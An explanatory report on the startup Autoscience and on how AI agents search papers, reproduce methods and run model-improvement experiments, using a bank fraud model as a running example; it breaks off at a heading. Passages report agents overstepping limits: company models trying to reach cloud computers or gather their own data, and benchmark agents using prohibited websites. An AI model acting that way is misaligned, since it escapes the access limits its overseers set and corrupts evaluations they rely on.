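# Autoscience and its AI agents for machine learning research

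## What is Autoscience, and what does it offer?

Autoscience is a startup in San Mateo, California, that builds AI systems to do machine learning research, which involves finding and testing better ways for computers to learn from data. On 18 March 2026, the news outlet Semafor reported that the company had developed a system of agents, AI programs that work towards a goal over many steps. The agents read published research papers, connect to a customer's machine learning software, and test changes there to try to improve the customer's models. Eliot Cowan, the chief executive, told Semafor that it is very hard for a person to read ten papers a week, while AI systems can read 17,000 and identify which ones matter for a particular modelling problem.

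The company had just raised $14 million. Semafor described it as part of a wave of "autonomous labs", including a Singapore-based one for pharmaceutical and biotechnology experiments that had raised $45 million the previous December. Autoscience's laboratory is virtual. An experiment there means changing a model, retraining it and checking whether it has improved.

### What it means to improve a model

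A bank that wants to stop fraudulent card payments has records of past payments, including the amount, the time, the shop and whether the payment turned out to be fraud. A *model* is a program that learns its behaviour from data like these. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. The model then scores each new payment, and the bank blocks or queries the ones with high scores. The model can learn from the records that two purchases an hour apart in different countries look suspicious, without anyone writing a rule for it.

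The model that the bank runs today is the *baseline*, which any change has to beat. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and catches no fraud. A more sensible measure is the share of fraud caught for a fixed number of false alarms. Suppose the baseline catches 70%. An engineer reads a paper about a new way to represent a cardholder's recent purchases, builds it into the model, retrains, and wants to know whether the share has gone up.

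A model can partly memorise the payments it trained on, so scoring the new version on them won't settle this. Doing well on training data but worse on new data is called *overfitting*. To check for it, the bank keeps some payments out of training, say September's, and scores every candidate on this *validation set*. After fifty candidates, though, the winner may lead partly by luck on September's payments, so the bank also holds back October's as a *test set*, which it uses only once, at the very end, on the model it has chosen. If that model catches 74% of the fraud in September and 71% in October, the bank should rely on the 71% figure and compare it with what the baseline caught in October.

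Autoscience proposes to give this cycle of reading, coding, training and scoring to agents. Each agent is built around a *language model*, a model that is trained on text and can read, write and produce code. A language model on its own only returns text. A developer turns it into an *agent* by giving it a goal and some tools, such as a way to search papers or run a program, and letting it act repeatedly, using the result of each step to choose the next. In the bank's case, the language model does the research on the fraud model.

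### From course projects to a company

The software began as a way to get through coursework. Cowan, who had worked on machine learning at MIT and at X, Alphabet's experimental-projects arm, had several final projects to do at once for machine learning seminars. He found the work "quite systematic and repetitive", according to *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025), an article in the trade magazine R&D World. He wrote a program to see how well an agent could come up with ideas, read the literature, implement something and write it up. It sped up one project a good deal, and Cowan concluded that automated AI research was close.

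Autoscience was founded in 2024, according to company profiles on Simplify (*Autoscience*) and Built In SF (*Autoscience Institute*). Buntz calls Cowan the founder, while Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) calls him a co-founder without naming another.

Autoscience came to public notice in March 2025 with Carl, an agent whose papers were accepted by reviewers for workshops (side events) at a large machine learning conference. According to AI News (2025), Carl draws on existing papers to form a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, then turns the results into figures and a finished paper. Staff still told Carl to continue or stop at certain stages, to save computing power, and corrected citations and formatting by hand. For the first paper, they also helped write the related work section and polish the language.

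The company said the stop signals did not influence the specifics of the research. That may be true of any single project, but a person who stops unpromising projects raises the average quality of those that remain, and choosing what to drop is a fair part of a researcher's job. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of how AI scientist systems go wrong, classifies Carl as an assistant with integral human oversight, separate from systems whose makers claim full automation.

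In April 2025, Cowan told Buntz that humans were better than AI at long-horizon planning and that the sensible first step was to combine the two. The company's goal, though, was full autonomy and, eventually, perhaps hundreds of thousands of automated researchers building on one another's work. At the time, he spoke of condensing ten years of AI research into one, but by March 2026 the stated aim was to do it in months.

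That wording comes from Autoscience's announcement of its $14 million seed round, an early investment in a young company. The venture capital firm General Catalyst led the round, and Toyota Ventures, Perplexity Fund, MaC Ventures and S32 joined it. Autoscience plans to use the money to hire more engineers and bring its service to a small number of Fortune 500 and large private companies.

### The service

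Autoscience describes two core systems. "Automated scientists" propose and test new algorithms, and "automated engineers" optimise and deploy the ones that pass. For the bank, the scientists would come up with the new way to represent recent purchases and check that it helps, and the engineers would make it fast and reliable enough for live payments. The company sells this as a managed service, which normally means that the supplier operates the system for the customer. It says the service runs hundreds of automated scientists at once, which continuously generate and ship improvements to the customer's models.

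The first deployments "target" high-stakes financial applications, manufacturing and fraud detection, but it is unclear how many are running or for whom. The choice of fields makes sense. For example, a program can score a fraud model without human input, and even a small rise in that score is worth money to a large bank.

The case for buying depends on Autoscience's claim that many machine learning teams are now held back less by a lack of computing power or data than by a shortage of people to think up and try new ideas. The company's main evidence is that more than 2,000 machine learning papers are published each week. No team can read that many, but it is much less clear how many of them would help a given fraud model. A bank with patchy records of which payments were fraudulent might gain more from fixing those records than from any number of new ideas.

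Some companies take months, or more than a year, to bring the latest research into their models. Cowan said this delay could make "six- or seven-figure differences" to a year's profits, but he didn't name a company or give a calculation (Buntz, 2026, *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*). Toyota Ventures, an investor in Autoscience, says on its website that the company delivers "production-ready improvements in days, not months", but it gives no example.

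### Carl and Mira

Autoscience offers this through Mira, which puts research ideas into the models customers already use, whereas Carl generates research hypotheses and writes papers. Cowan told Buntz in 2026 that he built Mira because a system that can do research on its own soon produces so much research that the hard part becomes "implementing those research ideas in your model" rather than finding good ideas.

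This is partly true. A year earlier Cowan had admitted that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read, and unread papers are no use to a bank. But Mira's task is harder than Carl's in some ways and easier in another. A change to the bank's model has to beat the bank's own baseline on its own payments, whereas a paper can use a public dataset and a comparison that its author picks. The changed model also has to return a score while the shopper is at the till. Many published methods would fail these tests, so Carl's success with reviewers is weak evidence for Mira. However, Mira doesn't need to be original and can use an idea from someone else's paper if it catches more fraud.

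It is less clear how the two names correspond to the "scientists" and "engineers", because the funding announcement uses neither name. Carl may be the scientists and Mira the engineers, but Buntz describes Mira as automating the whole path from hypothesis to deployed improvement, which covers both roles. The company also doesn't name the system that won a silver medal on Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions, and refers to it in the announcement only as "its system".

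Work on customers' models also calls for different safeguards. Cowan told Undark that Carl's built-in standards include preventing plagiarism and false attribution, making results reproducible, and using no human subjects or sensitive data. Card payment data is normally considered sensitive, so an agent that improves fraud models can hardly follow the rule against using sensitive data. Another control presumably replaces it, perhaps a closed environment on the customer's side.

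In 2025, Cowan told Buntz that it was "a very common thing" for the company's models to try to connect to cloud computers or collect their own data, and that Autoscience had completely blocked Carl from doing so in its experiments. A bank would want to know what the equivalent block is for Mira. Neither the funding announcement nor Cowan's interviews from the same month describe one.

### What Autoscience has not disclosed

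Autoscience has not said which language models drive its agents today. In 2025 Carl occasionally relied on newer OpenAI models that other software could not yet call automatically, so staff copied and pasted the output, according to AI News. A job advert, Autoscience's *Machine Learning Research Scientist*, suggests that the company is working on its own models. The person hired would fine-tune "reasoning models", language models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and train them further by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good results. The advert states that experience of building agents on top of other firms' models does not count as the required expertise.

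Cowan said much the same to Buntz in March 2026, when he described his goal as AI models that specialise in creating other AI models. Autoscience probably uses a mixture of general models from outside suppliers and some specially trained ones of its own, though this is an inference and the proportions are unknown. SiliconANGLE's *Autoscience builds automated research lab for machine learning models with $14M* (2026) went further and suggested that the company, by fitting its models closely to machine learning, had "arguably" solved the problem of general chatbots getting specialist science wrong, but it cites no test of this.

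Autoscience has disclosed equally little about its architecture. The system uses scientist and engineer agents, with many copies running at once, but the company has not explained how an agent decides which idea to pursue, what it remembers from failed attempts, or at what point a person approves a change before it reaches a live system. Autoscience has published no prices and named no customers.

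Most importantly, Autoscience has released no measured result from a customer's model. For the fraud example, such a result would include the baseline's and the new model's scores on a test set that the agents had never seen, ideally with the cost of the computing. Some secrecy is normal, since banks do not like to advertise how their fraud systems work, and a young company may have promised its clients confidentiality. However, confidentiality explains the missing customer names better than the missing numbers, because a supplier can report a percentage without saying whose model it was.

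Autoscience appears to have announced no new product, investment or paper between April and early December 2026. A September profile on Simplify still listed the March funding round as the company's only funding and its latest news. It put the staff at between 11 and 50, down 8% over six months, which could be one person in a firm of that size. An undated profile on Built In SF lists six employees, but it is probably older, because it presents Carl's workshop papers as recent news.

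Autoscience was still hiring in August, when Startup Jobs' *Autoscience* listed five open positions, and Simplify also listed five a month later. Earlier, when the company announced its funding, it was looking for a technical lead to direct the design and development of the core systems that power its research agents. The company posted the advert, *Senior / Staff Software Engineer* (2026), the day before Semafor's report and offered $300,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity.

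## How can an agent find the useful papers among thousands?

Autoscience has not published how its agents search for papers or rank them. Cowan mentioned 17,000 papers to Semafor as an example of what AI systems in general can read, and he didn't tie the number to a particular project. At the 2,000 machine learning papers a week that the company cites, 17,000 is about eight and a half weeks' output.

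### How much is there to read?

Machine learning researchers post most of their papers on arXiv, a free public archive, often before peer review. The archive's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 new papers in computer science, or about 2,600 a week. Autoscience's figure of 2,000 a week would be three-quarters of that, a high share that seems plausible because much of computer science now involves machine learning. The company MoClaw counted 114,888 papers in 2025 across the categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning and language, or about 2,200 a week. This supports Autoscience's figure, although MoClaw's count may include some papers twice if they were filed under two of the categories.

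The count is much smaller if it includes only new papers filed mainly under machine learning. On Friday 12 June 2026, arXiv's daily list for the field, *Machine Learning* (2026), had 314 entries, but only 121 met that definition. The rest were revised versions and papers from neighbouring fields. One day is a small sample, but at five lists a week it suggests about 600 new papers a week. At that rate, 17,000 papers would take more than six months to appear.

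Buntz also reports an estimate that the volume doubles roughly every 23 months. That fits only the artificial intelligence category, which by MoClaw's count grew from 3,407 papers in 2018 to 45,131 in 2025. MoClaw's three categories together took about 31 months to double. Computer science as a whole grows even more slowly. It had 2,454 new papers in January 2018 according to *Article statistics for 2018*, 4,635 in January 2022 according to *Article statistics for 2022*, and 8,432 in January 2025. At the 2022–2025 rate, it doubles every three and a half years. Some of the AI category's growth may come from authors labeling papers as AI that they would once have filed elsewhere.

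Cowan told Buntz that researchers have accepted that they will miss most of this work, and that they read what their colleagues talk about or what they come across at conferences. This filter is crude but reasonable, because colleagues tend to mention methods that worked for them. An agent without colleagues needs another way to choose papers.

### From a business problem to a shortlist

Autoscience's agents almost certainly search an index of papers and read a small part of what it contains, as the documented systems do. According to Buntz, Autoscience designed its systems to "maintain full context across the entire body of published research", but this can hardly be literal. ArXiv alone had received nearly three million papers by March 2026, according to *Monthly Submissions* (2026). Even 17,000 papers of 8,000 words each come to 136 million words, far more than a language model normally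 takes in at once.

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person supplies a research idea and an agent searches arXiv for relevant papers. For each query, the agent reads the abstracts of the top 20 results, fetches the full text of promising papers and adds the relevant ones to a collection. It repeats this with new queries until the collection reaches a set size. Agents at later stages use the collection to plan the experiments.

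An agent working for the bank has to start a step earlier, because the bank brings a problem but no research idea. "Fraud detection" is too vague to search with. A better description would include the conditions that could each make an otherwise excellent method fail: one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the bank learns of a fraud only when the customer complains weeks later, the data are tables of amounts, times and shop types, and the score has to be ready in a fraction of a second.

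The agent can use the description to search in two ways. A keyword search finds papers that contain particular words. A search by meaning uses a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The computer compares the list for the bank's problem with the list for every abstract and returns the closest matches.

Searching titles for keywords and searching by meaning miss different papers. arXiv's *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) lists *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*. A search of titles for "fraud" would miss it, although "highly imbalanced" means that one kind of case is much rarer than the other, which is the bank's difficulty. A search by meaning would probably find it, but that kind of search also returns papers that resemble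 the bank's problem in everything except the one condition that matters. A sensible agent therefore uses both methods and then reads the abstracts.

Suppose 20 of the 17,000 papers contain something that would improve the bank's model. If the agent reads every abstract, keeps 90% of the useful papers and wrongly keeps 1% of the others, it ends up with 18 useful papers and about 170 useless ones. The bank has the same problem when it searches its payments for something rare, because even a small error rate can produce far more false matches than real ones. Cutting the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave only about 17 useless papers, which would help the bank far more than finding the two useful papers the agent missed.

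The agent next reads the remaining papers in full. For each one, it should record what the method does, what data the researchers tested it on, what they compared it with, how much it improved results and how much computing it needed. Abstracts often omit the conditions under which a method works. It may need plenty of labelled examples, or its advantage may disappear against a well-tuned baseline.

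Finally, the agent has to decide what to try first. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called DeepEvolve that writes a few research questions, searches the web for answers, drafts several proposals and rates them itself. In early rounds its instructions favour proposals that are easy to carry out, and later they favour more ambitious ones. The chosen proposal includes an outline of the code.

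Agents are weak at rating their own work. Schmidgall and colleagues had people and language models review papers written by Agent Laboratory, and the automated reviewers gave an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave 3.8. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites a finding that automated reviewers concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. The bank doesn't need original ideas, so only the generous scoring would hurt it, because an agent that scores every paper highly can't rank them. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) similarly concludes that current systems are strong at search and drafting but much weaker at validating results and rejecting bad directions.

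### One paper, considered for the fraud model

The arXiv list of 12 June included an abstract by Grivet, Henrion and colleagues on anomaly detection, which means spotting data points unlike the rest. The abstract mentions fraud as an application, so either kind of search would find it. The method scores a new point by its squared distances from known points. Earlier methods of the same family had to invert a matrix, a grid of numbers, that grew exponentially with the number of columns in the data, so they were impractical for wide tables. The new method avoids this problem, and on a public collection of datasets it beat 14 other methods at ranking anomalies above ordinary cases.

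This paper belongs near the top of the list, judging by its abstract. The agent should next look for reasons to drop it.

The most serious one is that the bank's baseline learned from thousands of labelled frauds, whereas anomaly detectors usually learn what is normal without any labelled anomalies. Beating 14 other anomaly detectors is therefore little evidence that the method would beat the baseline.

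The agent should also check whether fraudulent purchases are unusual in the way the method requires. A careful thief can make the same purchases as most customers, and an honest customer's spending can look unusual during a honeymoon in Peru. If most of the bank's false alarms already come from travellers, scoring purchases by how unusual they are could produce more of them.

The bank may hold hundreds of millions of past payments, and it can't measure the distance to each of them while a shopper waits, so it would have to use a small sample and check that the method still works. It would also have to define distance, which is clear for amounts such as £10 and £50 but not for types of shop such as a florist and a petrol station.

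The paper could still be useful. The bank could keep its existing model and add the new score as another column of data, and training would set how much weight the score gets. Suppose the agent estimates a 10% chance that this raises the share of fraud caught by one percentage point, and the trial takes two hours of computing. The expected gain is 0.1 points, or 0.05 points an hour. A much older idea is to make each fraudulent payment count for more during training. If that has a 30% chance of adding half a point and takes ten minutes, its expected gain is 0.15 points, or 0.9 points an hour, so the agent should try it first.

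The arithmetic is simple, but the probabilities are guesses. An agent could make better guesses by recording past ones and what happened.

### Does searching the literature help?

Language models are already trained on many papers, so it isn't clear that an agent gains anything from looking up more. Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepEvolve, which builds on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and the best-scoring versions survive. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used an open-source reproduction. They ran it with and without "deep research", the steps in which agents plan questions, search the web and write a proposal.

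They made this comparison on two problems. In one, the program had to predict properties of molecules, and the starting algorithm scored 0.791. Without deep research, the best version scored 0.797 and appeared in the first generation, so later rewriting did not improve on it. With deep research, the best version scored 0.815 and appeared in the fifth generation. All the surviving versions produced with deep research beat the starting algorithm, compared with 24% without it.

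The other problem was to pack circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The score started at 0.389 and reached 2.735 without deep research and 2.981 with it. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore came without deep research, compared with only a quarter for the molecules. A plausible reason is that circle packing is a compact geometric puzzle that a language model can work on by trial and error, while chemistry has many specialist tricks worth looking up. Fraud detection probably falls somewhere between the two.

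The comparison covered only two problems. It removed the planning and the written proposal along with the search, so some of the benefit may come from thinking before coding. The molecule data are also a public benchmark, so an agent searching the web can find methods that other researchers developed for that dataset, whereas nobody has written papers about the bank's own payments.

For seven further problems, Liu and colleagues report only how the version of DeepEvolve with deep research compares with the starting algorithm. The results suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on how good that algorithm already is. The gain was 0.42% on an equation-solving task where the starting method was already close to the best known. It was 666% on circle packing, largely because the starting program suited only one number of circles and often failed on others. A large bank with a good fraud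 team is more like the equation-solving case, because it already has strong methods.

Liu and colleagues used language models that OpenAI has since surpassed several times. Newer models contain more knowledge, which should make looking up well-known methods less useful. But that knowledge can't include papers that appeared after training ended, and Autoscience offers to keep up with recent papers.

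### Can agents rebuild what they read?

*NatureBench* (2026) separates tests of reading, in which a system answers questions and cites its sources, from tests in which it must turn a paper into working code. The second kind matters more here, because finding the right paper is no use if the agent then implements its method incorrectly.

The best known test of whether agents can reproduce papers is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It covers 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to break the results down into a total of 8,316 pass-or-fail items. An agent received the paper without the original code and had to write its own. The researchers then ran that code on a clean machine so that the agent couldn't simply type in the published numbers. A language model graded the items. Some required only that the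 code looked right, some that it had run, and some that the results matched the paper's.

The best agent in 2025 scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. In 10 of 646 runs, agents used websites that the rules prohibited, and Starace and colleagues set those scores to zero.

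Alibaba has since reported a score of 93.0 on PaperBench for its Qwen 3.8 model, according to the news site Forkast. That is comparable with the 21.0% only if it comes from the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues also released Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. O1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, and the researchers found that scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated. A model from 2026 may also have seen much of the papers' original code in training, because it has been on the web since 2024. A test using papers published last week would avoid this problem.

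Agents do much worse outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (2026), from the company UniPat AI, contains 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, most of which involve specialised simulation software. The ten setups tested in October 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best average score was 59%, and the strongest setup scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no setup reached that threshold. Agents often built a reasonable simulation but failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim.

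PaperBench is the closer match in subject because a fraud model is machine learning. But the bank's own software, like an antenna simulator, is unfamiliar to the agent, and public papers don't explain it. The agent's result would probably fall between the two, and nearer the higher one if the bank's code is well organized.

If an agent makes a small mistake when building a good method, the trial fails, the agent rejects the idea, and the bank never learns that the method would have worked. An agent can reduce this risk by reproducing the paper's result on the paper's own data, if those are public, before moving to the bank's. This takes extra computing and may not be worth it for an idea that takes little computing to test.

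### Ideas that come from the agent

An agent can also propose a method that no paper contains. Language models are good at producing ideas that sound new, and in an earlier experiment expert reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than those from human researchers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the generator used in that experiment, which retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, where entries compete in pairs and winners go on to face other winners.

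Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested such ideas by having researchers carry them out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language processing, without revealing its source. AI had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts 19. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each building the method, running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method itself. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing the source of each idea. The table compares their scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers had given the same ideas before they were carried out.

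| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower afterward. Their scores also fell significantly more on each measure. When each idea is given one average score, none of the gaps after execution is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI ideas ended up worse. It does show that the early scores overrated them relative to the human ideas.

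Poor execution is unlikely to explain the fall. Reviewers judged the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. People working on AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other group, which might explain a little of the fall.

The size of the gap may well be out of date, because the generator used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. The test was also harsher than ordinary research because it didn't allow changes to the method, whereas a working agent can revise an idea after the first bad result or drop it within the hour. An agent that borrows from published papers, as Mira can, starts with ideas that have already worked in at least one experiment, though perhaps only the author's own.

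Si and colleagues' finding about prediction may last longer, because the judges were human experts. On most measures, an idea's scores on paper were only weakly related to its scores after execution. For excitement about the AI ideas, the relation was moderately negative, so the ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to disappoint. If experts can't tell in advance which of these ideas will work, an agent's ranking of its own ideas deserves little trust, and a customer's money is better spent on many cheap trials than on a more sophisticated ranking.

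## How does an agent turn an idea into a better model?

Suppose the agent starts with the idea on its list that needs the fewest resources to test: making each fraudulent payment count for more during training. It has to build the change into the bank's model, measure the effect and decide what to try next. Autoscience has not described how its agents do this. Researchers at Google, Meta and elsewhere have published detailed descriptions of similar agents, and nearly all of these agents repeat the same few steps.

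### One round of the experiment loop

The agent starts by reading the bank's code and looking at its data. It has to learn what each column means, how the code divides payments into training and validation sets, and how long a training run takes. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that runs small test scripts at this stage to measure speed and memory use on a sample. The agent uses the results to work out whether a full training run would fit the machine and the time available.

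Next, the agent trains and scores the existing model without changing anything. The bank believes its baseline catches 70% of fraud. If the agent gets 66%, it has to find out what is different, perhaps the version of a software library or the months of data. Otherwise it might raise the figure to 69% and report a gain of three points, even though the new model is worse than the one the bank already runs.

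The agent then writes the change. The weighting idea may need only one new line of code, which multiplies the penalty for each missed fraud by ten. The agent shouldn't add a new column of data at the same time, because if the score rose, the agent couldn't tell which change had helped. In Pro² Agent, a separate reviewing agent reads each change before the run and rejects any that alters more than one thing, unless the alterations have to be made together.

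The agent then trains the changed model and scores it on the validation set. The code often crashes first, and the agent has to read the error message, fix the code and start again. Once it has a score, the agent records it with the change, the training time and any likely explanation. It keeps the change if the score has improved enough and otherwise restores the previous version. Then it picks the next thing to try.

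### A small example: Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a very small version of this loop, in March 2026. In it, an agent works on the training code of a small language model using a single GPU, the type of chip that does most machine learning calculation.

Only three files matter. `program.md` holds a person's instructions to the agent in plain English. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The agent may not change `prepare.py`, which prepares the training text and computes the score, or install new software packages.

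Each run trains the model for five minutes, not counting start-up. The score is *validation bits per byte*, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct byte (roughly one character) a probability of one half would score 1.0. The agent keeps the change if the score falls and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a progress chart from Karpathy's announcement. The chart covers 83 experiments. The agent kept the changes from 15 of them, and the other 68 brought no improvement.

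adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a session of ten and a half hours, which is long enough for at most 126 runs. The score improved by 2.82%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. That sounds tiny, and in terms of probability it means that the model went from giving a typical correct byte about 50.1% to about 51.1%. But skilled researchers had already tuned this code for months, so there was little easy improvement left.

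The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its numbers. This probably helped because smaller batches allow more adjustments in five minutes. The agent also gave the model nine layers and changed a setting in how it represents the positions of words. It then added *regularisation*, a mild penalty that discourages overfitting, to a part of the model that had none, which the code's maintainers had missed.

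In a longer run on a 12-layer model, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 real improvements, according to freeCodeCamp. That is a success rate of about 3%, compared with 18% in the chart of 83 experiments. One would expect the rate to fall as the code gets better.

An agent that compares 700 versions on the same validation text will keep some that scored well by luck, so it was important that Karpathy then tried the changes on a larger model. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, they also helped a 24-layer model and cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Changes that had only been lucky on a small model would be unlikely to make a larger one train 11% faster.

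Autoresearch is closer to Mira's task than most academic tests of agents are, because the agent starts from working code that experts have already improved. The bank's agent would also have to start from such code, but its experiments would be slower. If a fraud model took an hour to train, 700 runs would take about a month on one machine.

### How this differs from older automated machine learning

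Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML (automated machine learning), which Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. In AutoML, an expert lists possible settings, and a program searches for the best combination. For the fraud model, the list might contain five learning speeds, four model sizes and three weights for fraudulent payments, or 60 combinations in all. The program could try all 60, or use early results to guess which of the others are worth trying.

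AutoML can only choose from a predefined set of options. It could find that a weight of ten works better than a weight of five, but it couldn't invent a column for the time since the cardholder last bought something in another country. An agent writes code, so it can invent a column like that.

The critics do have a point, because batch size, the number of layers and the position setting are all single numbers that an expert could have put on a list of options to try, and batch size gave the largest gain. The missing regularisation is a better argument for agents, because it could have been on the list only if somebody had noticed that it was missing.

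AutoML also costs little to run and is predictable, so a good agent uses it for suitable tasks. Pro² Agent does something similar. It first tests ideas that change the model, the algorithm or the data, then freezes all three and spends its remaining time tuning settings such as the learning rate.

### What the agent needs from a company

Autoresearch needs only one GPU and a folder of files, but a bank's fraud model depends on several systems that belong to different teams. Connecting an agent to those systems may take longer than running the first few experiments. The published agents show what most of these connections have to do.

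The agent needs its own copy of the code, which it can change without affecting anyone else. Companies usually store code in a *repository*, a system that keeps every past version. Pro² Agent creates a separate branch of the repository for each experiment and deletes the branch if the idea fails, so a bad change can't carry over into the next experiment.

The agent also needs data, but it shouldn't have access to all of it. If it could see which validation payments were fraudulent, it could train on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Pro² Agent therefore sends its predictions to a separate grading service and receives only a score. A bank could use the same setup and give the agent no access to its test set.

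Training runs can take hours, so the agent must be able to start one, check on it and do other work while it runs. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave their agent tools to run several jobs in the background, read their output and cancel them. Another tool reported how busy the hardware was and how much time remained. With these tools, the agent can cancel a clearly failing run after ten minutes instead of waiting four hours for the result.

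The bank's experiment logs would also be useful. Its engineers have probably already tried weighting fraud more heavily, and the logs might show that this worked until it produced too many false alarms at Christmas.

Most of the research leaves out deployment, which means putting the new model into live use. In the usual tests, an agent only has to submit a file of predictions. At the bank, every column that the model uses must be available while the shopper waits. A column that the bank calculates overnight would work very well in an experiment but be out of date when the shopper pays. A cautious bank would let the agent propose a model, have a person approve it, and run it alongside the old one for some weeks without letting it block any payments.

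### The agent as a search

After a few dozen experiments, the agent has many versions of the fraud model and must decide which one to build on. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the agent's work as a growing graph, in which each point is a version of the code and each arrow leads from one version to another made from it.

An agent then consists mainly of a score, a search policy and a set of operators. The score is a function *F* that gives each version *v* a value between 0 and 1, usually from validation data. The search policy chooses the version to work on next. The operators are the kinds of step that the agent can take:

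- *Draft* writes a new solution from scratch.
- *Debug* repairs one that crashed.
- *Improve* changes one that works.
- *Crossover* combines two.
- *Memory* selects which past results the language model sees before it writes anything.

A complete definition also needs a rule for choosing the operator and a rule for stopping, such as a limit of 24 hours.

*Greedy search* always works on the version with the highest *F*(*v*). This is simple and often works well, but it can get stuck. If the best fraud model so far is a collection of decision trees, greedy search will keep adjusting the trees and never return to a neural network that started slightly worse but had more room to improve.

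*Tree search* gives credit to versions that the agent has explored less. Toledo and colleagues use a standard formula:

value = average score + *c* × √(ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to this version)

The constant *c* sets how much the agent favours exploration. Suppose the decision trees average 0.8 after eight visits and the neural network has 0.6 after one, so their shared parent has nine visits. With *c* at zero, the agent would stay with the trees because their average is higher. With *c* at 0.25, the trees get a value of 0.93 and the network gets 0.97, so the agent works on the network. If that attempt also scores 0.6, the network's value drops to 0.87 and the agent returns to the trees.

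*Evolutionary search* keeps a fixed number of versions and randomly picks one or two to build on, favoring those with higher scores. If three versions score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, their chances of being picked are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The agent improves one version or combines two, and the result replaces the weakest. Combining two could give the bank a model with the weighting from one version and the purchase history from the other.

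### The 2025 result on MLE-bench lite

To compare these policies, Toledo and colleagues used MLE-bench, which has become the standard test for such agents. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions in areas such as images, text and tables. Kaggle doesn't release its test answers, so OpenAI split the public training data into new training and test sets. An agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have won that medal against the human competitors in the original competition. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze means the top 10%. Agents usually have 24 hours per competition.

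MLE-bench lite is a subset of 22 easier competitions. AIDE, an existing agent that uses greedy search, won medals in 39.6% of its attempts there. The best new combination, tree search with improved operators, raised this to 47.7%.

Most of the gain came from the operators. When the researchers kept greedy search and changed only the operators, the rate reached 45.5%. When they kept AIDE's operators and switched to tree or evolutionary search, they saw almost no benefit, because the agent still made the same kind of change to whatever it chose to work on.

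The new operators prompted the language model for simple solutions first and more complicated ones later, and encouraged it to reason at more length. When improving a version, the model received only earlier attempts to improve that version, which made it less likely to repeat itself. When debugging, it received the whole history of failed repairs so that it wouldn't undo one fix while making another.

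Changing the software and hardware the agent ran on raised its score by almost 11 points, more than the 8 points from better operators and search together. AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model had originally won medals in 35.2% of attempts. The same agent and model won them in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own environment. They credit the environment's greater reliability, but they also used a much more powerful GPU than OpenAI's standard one, which may explain part of the gain. They later reran their best agents in a newer version of the environment and won medals in 55% of attempts.

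### MARS: counting the cost of each experiment

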